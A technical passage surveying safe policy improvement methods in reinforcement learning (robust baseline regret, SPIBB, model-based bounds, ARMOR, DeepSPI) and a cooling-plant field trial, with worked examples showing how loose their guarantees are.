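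The guaranteed gain of 1/2 is an average over the policy's random choice between two actions. In a single run, the policy takes one of them, and if it is the wrong one for the true model, the return only equals the baseline's.

### The cost of a tractable version

The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Petrik and colleagues prove this by using the choice of transition probabilities to encode Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Even computing the worst-case difference for a fixed new policy is NP-hard.

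The difficulty comes from comparing both policies under the same transition probabilities, which is also what makes the method less conservative. In an ordinary robust MDP, the worst case minimizes one policy's return, and the worst transition distribution can be found one state at a time. Here the worst case minimizes the new policy's return minus the baseline's. Where both policies take the same action, a single transition distribution affects both returns. Whether a good or a bad outcome there reduces the difference depends on which policy reaches that state more often, which depends in turn on the transition distributions in the other states.

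The conflict disappears if the designer knows the transitions under the baseline's actions exactly. The baseline's return is then the same on every model in the set, so subtracting it does not change which policy is best, and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm assumes this, setting e(x, u) to zero wherever u is the baseline's action and solving the resulting robust MDP. They justify the assumption by arguing that the data usually come from the baseline, so its transitions are the best estimated, and that errors in shared transitions often affect both policies alike, as in the example with returns of 10 and −10.

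Under this assumption the algorithm loses its guarantee, because the smaller set may no longer contain the true model. Suppose a state has two actions, each of which ends the task with a reward of 1 or 0. The baseline's action succeeds with probability 0.7, but a short log gives an estimate of 0.5. The other action has an estimated probability of 0.65, and its error limit implies a true probability of at least 0.6. Because the algorithm treats the 0.5 estimate as exact, it switches to the other action, which can lower the true return by 0.1. If it had allowed for error in the baseline's estimate, the two ranges would have overlapped and it would not have switched entirely.

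Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, also object that if the baseline is random and gives every action some probability, the algorithm assumes zero error everywhere and just optimizes the policy for the estimated model. They left the algorithm out of their experiments for this reason, and because the safety test that would restore the guarantee failed every time they tried it.

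*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) treats the easier case in which the operator already knows the baseline's return, for example from long use. The method that needs the least computation subtracts a penalty of γR_max e(x, u)/(1 − γ) from each reward, where R_max is the largest possible absolute reward. The resulting adjusted return is a lower bound on the true return, so the method accepts a new policy if its adjusted return exceeds the baseline's known return. At γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, an error of 0.1 everywhere means a penalty of 1.9 per step, nearly twice the largest reward. No policy can then have an adjusted return above −18, so the method can replace only a baseline whose return is below −18, when the worst possible return is −20. Solving the robust MDP takes more computation but accepts every policy that the penalty method would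 accept, and sometimes others.

### How far the safe policy may be from the best one

A method that always returned the baseline would also be safe, so Petrik and colleagues bound how much return their exact solution π_S gives up relative to the optimal policy π*:

J(π*) − J(π_S) ≤ 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² × (ē* + ē₀).

Here ē* and ē₀ are the average errors over the states that the optimal policy and the baseline visit, respectively. The loss also never exceeds the baseline's loss, because π_S is safe.

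At R_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, the factor in front is 760. With a uniform error of 0.1, both averages are 0.1 and the bound is 152. All returns lie between −20 and 20, so the bound is almost four times the largest possible difference between two policies, which is 40. It is informative only when the uniform error is below about 0.026, which takes about 70,000 samples of every state-action pair with 25 states and 4 actions. Petrik and colleagues describe the bound as tight, but the example in their proof must have returns that are possible in the MDP, so at these settings it works only for errors up to about 0.0125.

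They also present this bound as stronger than the one for the naive policy, which is optimal on the estimated model and has no safety guarantee. The naive bound uses the largest error anywhere in place of the two averages. For a uniform error it is 76, half the bound for the safe policy. The safe policy's bound is therefore stronger only when errors are small along the paths of the baseline and the optimal policy and large elsewhere. This is plausible if a good baseline collected the data, but it isn't guaranteed.

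### Tests of the approximate algorithm

The experiments test the approximate algorithm because the exact one is intractable. Petrik and colleagues used a model of customers using a website, with 36 states and 4 actions, and varied the number of samples, averaging the results over 40 runs. With few samples, the naive policy could be much worse than the baseline. The approximate algorithm still improved on the baseline, because it kept the baseline's actions where the errors were large. It did well even though a uniformly random policy collected the data, which meant the baseline's own transitions couldn't be assumed to be the best estimated.

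The other test was buying and selling energy with a battery. The physics of the battery was known and only the price movements were uncertain, so the learner had to estimate transitions among 10 price levels rather than transitions for 1,000 state-action pairs. The baseline was the optimal policy for a realistic simplification of the problem with 3 price levels. The approximate algorithm had the best average results over 5 runs in most cases. The guarantee is about whether a single run falls below the baseline, and averages over 40 runs in the first test and 5 in this one give little evidence of how often that happened.

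### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues designed safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method that is easy to compute but does not try to find the best guaranteed improvement. SPIBB assumes that the baseline is known and that the data came from running it.

The algorithm counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log and marks every pair with fewer than N occurrences as uncertain. It then runs policy iteration on the estimated model, but in each state the new policy must give every uncertain action the same probability as the baseline does. All the remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.

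Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such update for a state with four actions. The last column shows a relaxed variant, which can give an uncertain action less probability than the baseline does but not more.

| Estimated value | Baseline probability | Enough samples | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
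| 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Neither version raises the probability of the action with the highest estimated value, 4, because the log has too few samples to support that estimate. The relaxed variant outperformed SPIBB in most experiments and was usually safer, but the safety proof doesn't cover it.

Engineers usually use deterministic controllers, and the log of a deterministic baseline contains only one action per state. Every other action has a count of zero, so SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged. SPIBB can improve on the baseline using the baseline's own log only if the operator let the baseline vary its actions during data collection.

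The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the return of the new policy is at least the baseline's minus

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × log(2n m 2ⁿ/δ) ) − G,

where V_max is the largest possible return in absolute terms and G is the improvement over the baseline on the estimated model. G is never negative, since the baseline is one of the policies that the algorithm may choose.

To prove this, Laroche and colleagues group each well-sampled action with the steps after it, in which the policy does what the baseline would do until the next well-sampled choice. They treat each group as one long action, and any policy that the algorithm may choose consists of these long actions. The proof assumes that the baseline generated the log, so the log contains at least N samples of each long action and its outcome. With N samples, the estimated distributions are within ε = √((2/N) × log(2n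 m 2ⁿ/δ)) of the true ones, and the estimated return of any allowed policy is within 2εV_max/(1 − γ) of its true return. Applying this bound once to the new policy and once to the baseline gives the total of 4εV_max/(1 − γ), from which the estimated improvement G is subtracted.

### The sample size behind the guarantee

Solving the theorem for N, with G set to zero because nobody knows it in advance, gives

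N = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log(2n m 2ⁿ/δ).

The main test problem of Laroche and colleagues has 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. Its only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so V_max = 1. For a permitted shortfall of ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the first factor is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 24.9, so N, the number of samples needed for a single state-action pair, is about 32 million. Changing the policy freely in all 25 states would take at least 3.2 billion recorded steps.

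Laroche and colleagues used thresholds N from 5 to 100 in their experiments. Before subtracting the estimated improvement, the theorem permits a shortfall of about 253 at N = 5 and about 56 at N = 100. Returns in this problem lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at any of these thresholds.

The required count N grows with V_max²/(1 − γ)², so longer horizons require more samples. If every step can give a reward of 1, V_max is 1/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.95 multiplies the count by 400, to about 13 billion per pair. If every pair in the MDP has enough samples, no copying is necessary, and a result that Laroche and colleagues derive from the earlier work requires a quarter as many samples per pair, or 8 million in the test problem. SPIBB's contribution is a guarantee that holds even when some pairs have too few samples, though it requires more samples for each of the others.

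### Results with small thresholds

The algorithm worked well with thresholds of 5 to 100, which the theorem doesn't cover. The main test problem is a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent travels from one corner to the opposite corner. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.75, to either side with probability 0.1 each, and backwards with probability 0.05. The baseline has a return of 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated logs of 10 to 10,000 trajectories and repeated the whole procedure 100,000 times, which let them report the mean of the worst 1 per cent of runs as well as the overall mean.

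Optimizing the estimated model without a safeguard improved on the baseline on average, but the worst runs were far below the baseline, sometimes even with large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the log held only one or two samples of them, and a lucky outcome made a bad action look excellent. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in the worst 1 per cent of runs, except that it sometimes fell slightly below it with low thresholds on the smallest logs. A threshold of 20 was safer than 5 and still came close to optimal on large logs.

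The policy with the best worst-case return performed worst. It stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data and the transition probabilities were least uncertain, instead of heading for the goal. The test that compares a candidate's worst case with the baseline's best case has a usable proof and would have kept this policy from being deployed, but it rejected every candidate in these experiments, so the policy never changed. The method that did improve the policy in this problem had no usable proof.

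Results on randomly generated MDPs depended on the quality of the baseline. A poor baseline was easy to beat, and SPIBB was more cautious than necessary on small logs. A strong baseline is the more relevant case for an operator whose controller already works. When the baseline's performance was 90 per cent of the way from that of a random policy to that of the optimal one, only SPIBB and its relaxed variant avoided serious losses in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

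Laroche and colleagues also tried a version with a neural network on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and velocities. No theorem covers this version. States never repeat exactly in this setting, so they replaced counts with a measure of how many similar states the log contained. On logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, a standard deep learning algorithm did worse than the baseline on average. The SPIBB version, trained on the same logs, did better than the baseline on average at thresholds of 1 and above, and in the worst tenth of 300 runs at thresholds of 8 and above.

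### Tighter bounds and shared structure

Most of the logarithm in the SPIBB bound comes from 2ⁿ, which allows for an action that might lead to any of the n states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen et al., 2023) removes this term by splitting each transition into a series of yes-or-no steps. The first step determines whether the system moves to state 1, the next determines whether it moves to state 2 if it did not move to state 1, and so on. The rewritten MDP gives every policy the same return as the original. It has more states, at most n²m, but the logarithm shrinks from log(2n m 2ⁿ/δ) to log(8n²m²/δ). The algorithm stays the same because the rewritten MDP is used only in the proof. A second version of the bound replaces the general inequality for the L1 distance with an exact calculation for two outcomes, based on the beta distribution.

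The table gives the number of samples per state-action pair for 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. The last column comes from a normal approximation.

| States | Original SPIBB bound | Two-outcome bound | Beta bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million | 22 million |

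The original count grows in proportion to the number of states, while the new ones grow only with its logarithm, so the gain is largest for large problems. But the two-outcome bound still contains the factor 32V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²), which alone is over a million, and Wienhöft and colleagues call the resulting counts infeasible in practice. In their experiments, they chose a threshold for the original method, calculated the shortfall it permitted, and ran SPIBB with the smaller threshold that gives the same shortfall under the new bounds. On the 25-state grid, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data.

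Another line of work relaxed the rule of copying the baseline exactly, letting the policy move further from the baseline as samples accumulate. Wienhöft and colleagues report that its safety proof has a gap because it relies on an assumption that rarely holds. A corrected version has a valid proof, and its average return in tests was only slightly lower.

Knowledge about the system can reduce the amount of data needed far more than a sharper inequality can. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) considers systems in which several transitions share the same unknown probabilities. For example, a robot on a slippery floor may slip with the same probability everywhere. The method pools samples from all such transitions, so a state-action pair can reach the sample threshold with the help of data from other pairs. It also removes any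 action whose best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst-case outcome, since such an action can't be part of an optimal policy and no data about it are needed.

Pooling and removal each cut the amount of data needed by about two orders of magnitude on some of the five test problems and made no difference on others. Pooling also lets a misleading run of samples distort many estimates at once, and on some problems the worst of the 1,024 runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues point out that all the losses stayed within the permitted shortfall, but that is a weak standard at the thresholds they used. For a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, the permitted shortfall was about 41 at a threshold of 200 and 19 at a threshold of 1,000. If each round is worth one point won or lost, no two policies can differ by more than 40, so any policy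 would meet the limit at a threshold of 200.

In 2026, there was still a gap between the proofs and practice. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the data requirement for the original guarantee as substantial and presents SPIBB, with its adjustable threshold, as the practical alternative. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) say in *Deep SPI* that existing guarantees mostly concern small finite problems and fixed logs, and they extend the theory to learners that keep collecting data and use neural dynamics models.

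### Estimating the return without a model

High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the model-free counterpart of these methods. It uses importance sampling to estimate what a new policy would have earned from a log that the baseline produced. The estimate multiplies the return of each recorded trajectory by a weight,

w = [ π(u₀|x₀)/π₀(u₀|x₀) ] × [ π(u₁|x₁)/π₀(u₁|x₁) ] × …,

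which is large if the new policy would have been more likely to take the recorded actions. The transition probabilities would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, and the estimate is correct on average for any dynamics. The method then computes a lower confidence limit on the new policy's return and deploys the policy only if this limit is above the baseline's return.

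Laroche and colleagues note an advantage of this guarantee, which is that it doesn't depend on a model and extends to infinite state spaces. Its weakness is that each trajectory's weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each step. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions at random and the new policy always takes one particular action in each state. Over 20 steps, only about one recorded trajectory in a million agrees with the new policy throughout. That trajectory gets a weight of about a million, and all the others get zero. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. The count SPIBB requires grows only polynomially, but it starts in the millions.

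On the 25-state grid, high-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe and more cautious than plain optimization when data were scarce. Laroche and colleagues tried several settings of its permitted failure probability and reported the best one, 0.9. At that setting the nominal guarantee may fail nine times out of ten, so here too the good results came from parameters for which the theorem guarantees little.

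### Improvement on every model without convergence

Evaluating policies on every model in an uncertainty set doesn't by itself rule out unstable policies. In the earlier example of the plant x′ = ax + u with an uncertain a, the lower-cost policy u = −1.1x would pass even the strict test that compares its worst-case cost with the baseline's best-case cost, although its closed loop is unstable on some of the models.

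SPIBB can't change the policy in rarely visited states, where trust region updates can change it most, but changes in well-sampled states alone can still stop the system from converging. Suppose that in state 1 the controller has two actions. One costs 10 and moves the system to the target, where all further costs are zero. The other costs 1 and moves it to state 2, from which it returns to state 1 at no cost. The baseline chooses the first action on 99 per cent of its visits to state 1, so it reaches the target with probability 1. At γ = 0.9, its expected cost from state 1 is about 9.99. Once the log has enough samples of both actions, SPIBB always chooses the second. This lowers the cost to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, but the system then alternates between states 1 and 2 for ever. This can happen even when the model is exactly right, and the policy in state 2 is the same as the baseline's.

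Without discounting, the cost of that cycle would be infinite. The SPIBB theorem doesn't cover this case because it divides by 1 − γ, but the two-line argument of Petrik and colleagues doesn't use discounting. Suppose that γ = 1, every state except the target has a positive cost, and the baseline's expected cost is finite on every model in the set. A policy that is at least as good as the baseline on every model then also has a finite expected cost on every model, so in a finite MDP it reaches the target and stays there with probability 1. The operator would first have to show that the baseline itself reaches the target on every model in the set. This can fail for a set built only from sample counts, because a few missing samples may allow a model in which the baseline never reaches the target.

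## Policies trained in learned neural models

For systems with continuous states, where sample counts are little use, designers usually fit a neural network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. They then train the policy on trajectories that the network simulates, which costs far less than running the machine. A proof about the policy's return has to account for the network's errors, including those in states that the data hardly cover.

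### How prediction errors grow in simulation

Suppose that each one-step prediction is wrong by at most ε. In a simulation, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so the second step starts from a slightly wrong state and adds a new error. Let L, the Lipschitz constant of the simulated closed loop, be the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. After H steps, the error is at most

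ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a growth rate of roughly εLᴴ/(L − 1), so small errors can grow very quickly in long simulations unless L is below 1.

L depends on the policy as well as the plant. On the plant x′ = 2x + u, the halving policy gives L = 0.5, and with a one-step error of 0.01 the accumulated error never exceeds 0.02. With no control, L is 2, and the same one-step error can grow to 10.23 after ten steps. Long simulations are therefore more accurate for policies that pull the state strongly towards the target than for policies that let it diverge.

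Training also favours policies whose returns the model overestimates, an effect known as model exploitation. Suppose 100 policies all have a true return of 10, and the model's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5 on average, so the selected policy will look about 25 per cent better than it is.

Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which the policy that collected the data almost never takes an action that leads to a region where all rewards are negative. The model predicts a reward of 20 there, but the region makes up so little of the data that this mistake barely changes the average training error. Yet the best policy in the model always takes that action.

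### The bound behind model-based policy optimization

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, tried to limit both effects with a bound on the true return. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the new policy π and the data-collecting policy π₀ at any state. Let ε_m be the average total variation distance between the predicted and true outcomes over the states that π₀ visits, taken at the time step where it is largest. If Ĵ(π) is the return in the model and R_max the largest absolute reward, then

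J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − C, with C = 2γR_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4R_max ε_π/(1 − γ).

The proof goes through the old policy's true return, J(π₀), and adds two limits. Changing the policy on the real system changes the return by at most

A = 2γR_max ε_π/(1 − γ)² + 2R_max ε_π/(1 − γ).

The gap between J(π₀) and Ĵ(π) is at most B, which has the same form as A but with ε_m + ε_π in the first term. C is the sum of A and B. Both A and B rely on the reasoning behind the trust region bound, which is that two runs take time to separate if they rarely differ at any one step.

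Janner and colleagues conclude that an improvement of more than C in the model guarantees an improvement on the real system, but their bound can never certify that the new policy π beats π₀, the policy that collected the data. The limit B holds in both directions, so Ĵ(π) is at most J(π₀) + B. Since C = A + B, subtracting C leaves a guaranteed return of at most J(π₀) − A. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and both errors at 0.001, A is 20 and B is 39.8, so the highest return the bound can certify is 20 below the baseline's.

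### Branched rollouts

The bound also assumes that every simulation runs from the start of the task to its end. Janner and colleagues therefore analysed branched rollouts, which start from a state that the old policy really visited and run the new policy in the model for only k steps. Combining two of the terms in their result, the penalty is

2R_max × [ γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + 2ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ) ].

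As k grows, the first term falls because more of the return comes from the new policy, and the last term rises because the model contributes more error. One extra step reduces the first term by γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) and raises the last by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ), which is at least twice as much. Even with a perfect model, the penalty is therefore smallest at k = 0, where the model is not used.

The cause is the 2ε_π in the last term, which allows for the model being much less accurate on the new policy's states than on the old one's. To measure the actual loss of accuracy, Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data, then kept improving the policy without retraining the models and tracked the prediction error. The error increased as the policy moved away from the original, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

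If ε′ is the model's error on the new policy's states, the penalty becomes

2R_max × [ γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε′/(1 − γ) ],

and another step is worthwhile as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε′. The model is thus worth using only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy. At γ = 0.99, an error half the size of the policy change justifies about 69 steps. With ε_π = 0.01 and R_max = 1, this choice lowers the penalty from 200 to 169, while all returns lie between −100 and 100. The revised bound gives a reason to use the model but no useful assurance about the result. The ε′ that Janner and colleagues propose is also a linear extrapolation from measurements, which the true error may exceed.

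Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), uses an ensemble of neural networks and many short branched rollouts. On a simulated four-legged robot, it reached in 300,000 real steps the performance that soft actor-critic, a strong model-free method, reached in 3 million. The tests of rollout length used a one-legged hopping robot:

- Increasing the length from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best.
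- A fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit.
- Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate, but the resulting policies were worse than with shorter ones.
- Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

On the same robot, returns in the model and on the real task were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. Short rollouts seem to give a policy little opportunity to exploit the model's errors. But these results are evidence about average performance over five runs, and the theorem doesn't explain them quantitatively.

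Two later methods replaced the hand-set schedule. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a second function to predict the accumulated model error and uses it to choose the planning horizon. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts rollouts to the model's uncertainty. Shortly before MBPO, *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed training a model to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions at once, which avoids feeding its predictions back in. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, short rollouts are still common, alongside uncertainty estimates and models that predict a compressed representation of the state.

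### The reference policy as a floor

None of these changes protects a particular baseline. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) presents ARMOR, a method that does so through relative pessimism, which extends the idea of robust baseline regret to neural models. ARMOR works from a fixed log and keeps every model whose fit to the log is within a tolerance α of the best fit. It then looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy across those models. As in robust baseline regret, the reference policy's advantage over itself is 0 on every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case advantage is at least 0. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the reference if the true system is among the models.

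The reference policy need not be the one that collected the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with five cells in a row, where the agent starts in the middle and earns 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The log contains only moves to the left, while the reference always moves right. A policy learned from the log by ordinary methods would go left, since that is the best behaviour in the data. But one of the models that fit the log has a large reward on the right, and in that model any policy that goes left does worse than the reference. Relative pessimism therefore leads the learned policy to copy the reference where there are no data, much as SPIBB does, but without an explicit rule.

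The guarantee depends on three assumptions: the model class contains the true dynamics and reward, the policy class contains the reference, and α is large enough to keep the true model in the set. Setting α proportional to log(|𝓜|/δ), where |𝓜| is the number of models in the class, satisfies the third assumption with probability at least 1 − δ. A larger α can only make the method more conservative. If the model class only approximates the true system, the guarantee weakens by a term that accounts for the approximation error.

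The required tolerance is very large for a neural network. A network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each belongs to a class with log|𝓜| of about 2.2 million. With one million recorded steps and a proportionality constant of 1, the set would include models that assign each step, on average, only about a ninth of the probability that the best-fitting model does. The set would therefore contain many different systems, and a policy that has to beat the reference on all of them may have little freedom to change.

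If the baseline is optimal for at least one model in the set, no policy can beat it on that model, so the best worst-case advantage is exactly 0 and no improvement can be guaranteed. This would often apply to an engineer's controller that is optimal for a nominal model, provided the nominal model still fits the data.

The theorem also assumes that the learned policy exactly maximizes the worst-case advantage. *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a related problem with neural networks and leaves practical algorithms for approximating it to future work. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that the performance guarantee would fail if the search for the worst model stopped far from the minimum.

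An approximate version of ARMOR was tested on 14 datasets of simulated walking and hand movements, with near-expert reference policies that took actions outside the data. On 12 of the 14, the reference was better than the policy ARMOR learned from the data alone. When ARMOR was also given the reference, its policy was no worse than the reference on all 14 and clearly better on 5. "No worse" here means that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a weak test, but ARMOR did preserve good behaviour that the data did not contain.

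### Deep SPI

ARMOR has to search over models for the worst case, whereas DeepSPI, by Delgrange and colleagues, keeps a single model and limits how far the policy can move from the one that collected the data. DeepSPI is meant for learners that keep running on the real system. An encoder turns each observation, such as a camera image, into a smaller latent state, and the model predicts rewards and transitions between latent states.

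The neighbourhood of a policy contains every policy that can take the same actions and whose action probabilities are between 2 − c and c times the old ones in every state. The guarantee requires c to be below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, an action's probability can rise from 0.5 to at most about 0.505 in one update, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.99 takes at least 775 updates. The total variation distance between the two policies is at most (1 − γ)/(2γ), the same distance at which the trust region bound stops guaranteeing any gain.

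The theorem uses two average errors, both measured over the states and actions of the old policy. The reward loss L_R is the average absolute error of the predicted reward. The transition loss L_P is the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next latent state. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so a prediction close to the true state has a small error. Under total variation distance, by contrast, a model of a deterministic continuous system has the maximum error of 1 unless its prediction is exactly right.

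If D is the largest ratio of new to old action probability and T̄ the old policy's average episode length, the true improvement is at least the improvement in the model minus

ζ = T̄ × (L_R/γ + K_V L_P) × [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ].

The two terms in the last bracket account for the model's error under the new and old policies. K_V bounds how quickly values change between latent states. It equals K_R/(1 − γK_P), where K_R and K_P are the Lipschitz constants of the model's rewards and transitions under the new policy. This requires K_P to be below 1/γ.

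A designer can estimate some of these quantities from data but has to assume or enforce others.

| Quantity or condition | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Reward loss L_R | Estimated from the old policy's steps |
| Transition loss L_P | Estimated from the same steps, generally as an upper limit |
| Episode length T̄ | Measured, or replaced by a known upper limit |
| Both returns in the model | Simulated |
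| Largest probability ratio D | Computed at sampled states, assumed at all others |
| Lipschitz constants K_R and K_P | Known for discrete latent states; otherwise enforced through the network design or assumed |
| Every episode ends, in the system and in the model | Assumed |
| Encoder stays fixed during the policy update | Assumed by the theorem, but DeepSPI updates both together |

ζ can be very large even when the measured losses are small. With γ = 0.99, D = 1.005, episodes of 100 steps, Lipschitz constants of 1 and losses of 0.001, K_V is 100 and ζ is about 3,000. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no two policies can differ in return by more than 200. Reducing ζ to 1 would require both losses to be about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Delgrange and colleagues also derive a version that allows for sampling error when latent states are discrete. With the same γ, D and episode length, limiting the extra error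 to 1 with 90 per cent confidence would require more than 400 trillion steps for a single update.

### What DeepSPI achieved in tests

In one experiment, Delgrange and colleagues tested the encoder in a small maze where the agent enters one of two corridors at random. At the end of each corridor, it can move right for a small reward or move up. Moving up earns a larger reward in the common corridor but a heavy penalty in the rare one. If the encoder gives both ends the same latent state, moving up is worse on average than moving right. PPO learned such an encoder and always moved right, for a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI told the ends apart and earned about 8. In this test, the ratio limit was set as the theory requires.

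On 57 Atari video games with added randomness, DeepSPI had better aggregate scores than PPO and than a version of PPO that trains the same kind of model without limiting its effect on the policy. DeepSPI's transition loss was significantly lower than that of the modified PPO, but their reward losses did not differ significantly. A DeepSPI run took about an hour, compared with 17 minutes for PPO.

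DeepSPI trains its policy on real trajectories and uses the model mainly to improve the encoder. Delgrange and colleagues also tried DreamSPI, a variant that trains the policy on simulated trajectories, which is the situation the improvement theorem describes. DreamSPI learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the methods without simulated training. The Atari results are therefore better evidence for the training losses than for policies trained in a model.

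### States that the data did not visit

Requiring K_P < 1/γ limits how fast two states can separate in the simulated closed loop, but it doesn't rule out instability. For example, at γ = 0.99, the loop x′ = 1.005x satisfies the condition and still diverges. The condition also applies only to the model, and the two losses relate the model to the real system only on average over the states the old policy visits.

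Suppose the plant x′ = 2x + u has a motor limited to actions between −1 and 1, and the halving policy collects data from starts between −0.6 and 0.6. The policy never needs an action larger than 0.9 in magnitude, so a model without the motor limit predicts every recorded step exactly. The policy converges from every start in that model, but on the real system it diverges from any start above 1 or below −1.

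Relative pessimism would also include a model with the motor limit, if the class contains one, because that model fits the data equally well. But the method only guarantees that the new policy does no worse than the baseline. In that model the baseline diverges when started at x = 1.1, so a new policy can diverge from there too and still meet the guarantee.

A few samples from the missing region might not reveal the problem either. At x = 1.1, the model predicts a next state of 0.55, but the actual next state is 1.2. If one in a thousand recorded steps started there and all other predictions were exact, the average transition error would be only 0.00065.

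## Cooling plants run by reinforcement learning

When no theorem gives a useful bound on a learned policy's return, an operator can run the policy and the baseline on the same machine and compare the measurements. Cooling plants suit such trials because they log their energy use and most mistakes cause a gradual rise in temperature. However, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11 per cent of studies of reinforcement learning for building control involved a real building.

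### Two chiller plants with a rule-based baseline

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at two chiller plants, which cool the water that carries heat out of large buildings. A chiller is a refrigeration machine that moves heat from this water into a second loop, and cooling towers then release the heat outdoors. One plant served several university buildings, and the other served a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

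The baseline at both sites was a set of fixed rules from Trane, a building management company. The rules switch equipment on and off and choose setpoints, which are target values such as water temperature. A separate controller inside each machine tracks the setpoint.

The learned policy, BCOOLER, took over choosing the setpoints but left the inner controllers in place. Every five minutes it reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 values, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. For each candidate action, ten neural networks predict the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes and how far 24 constrained measurements would rise or fall. BCOOLER scores up to 100,000 candidates that satisfy 59 limits on actions, discards those likely to break a limit on the measurements, and usually takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use. In 5 per cent of steps, about 14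 times a day, it tries a promising but uncertain action instead.

BCOOLER adds one standard deviation of the ten predictions to its estimates as a safety margin. This margin resembles the error limits in robust methods, but there is no proof that the true error stays within it. Even if the errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, an action that barely passed the check would break its limit about 16 per cent of the time.

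The historical log covered less than a year. Because the rules are deterministic, many actions never varied, and networks trained on the log predicted well without using the actions. This lack of variation would also have made SPIBB return the baseline unchanged. Luo and colleagues used engineering knowledge to test the networks, for example by checking whether predicted energy use rose when too many chillers ran at low load. They eventually trained only on data that BCOOLER had collected, about 300 samples a day, although the historical log was roughly ten times as large.

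Trane's rules controlled the plant until an operator switched BCOOLER on. Control returned to those rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Trane and the researchers could also switch BCOOLER off by hand. The building management system checked every action and could change it before it reached the equipment, and a fixed rule determined how many chillers to run. These safeguards are based on engineering judgement and lack the stability proof that some other fallback rules have.

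### Alternating days

Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the rules in control on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each change of controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so they were probably a stronger baseline than the average plant's controller.

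Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Alternating the controllers for three months gives each about 45 days. If adjusted energy use varied independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the 95 per cent interval around a 9 per cent saving would be about 4 percentage points either way. With a standard deviation of 20 per cent, it would be about 8 points either way, and the lower end would be close to zero.

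The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, and the cumulative figure grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that additional data, software fixes or autumn weather may explain the growth. They retrained the networks every day, so the 9 and 13 per cent savings came from a changing policy and the engineers who maintained it, and are not estimates of J(π) for any fixed policy π.

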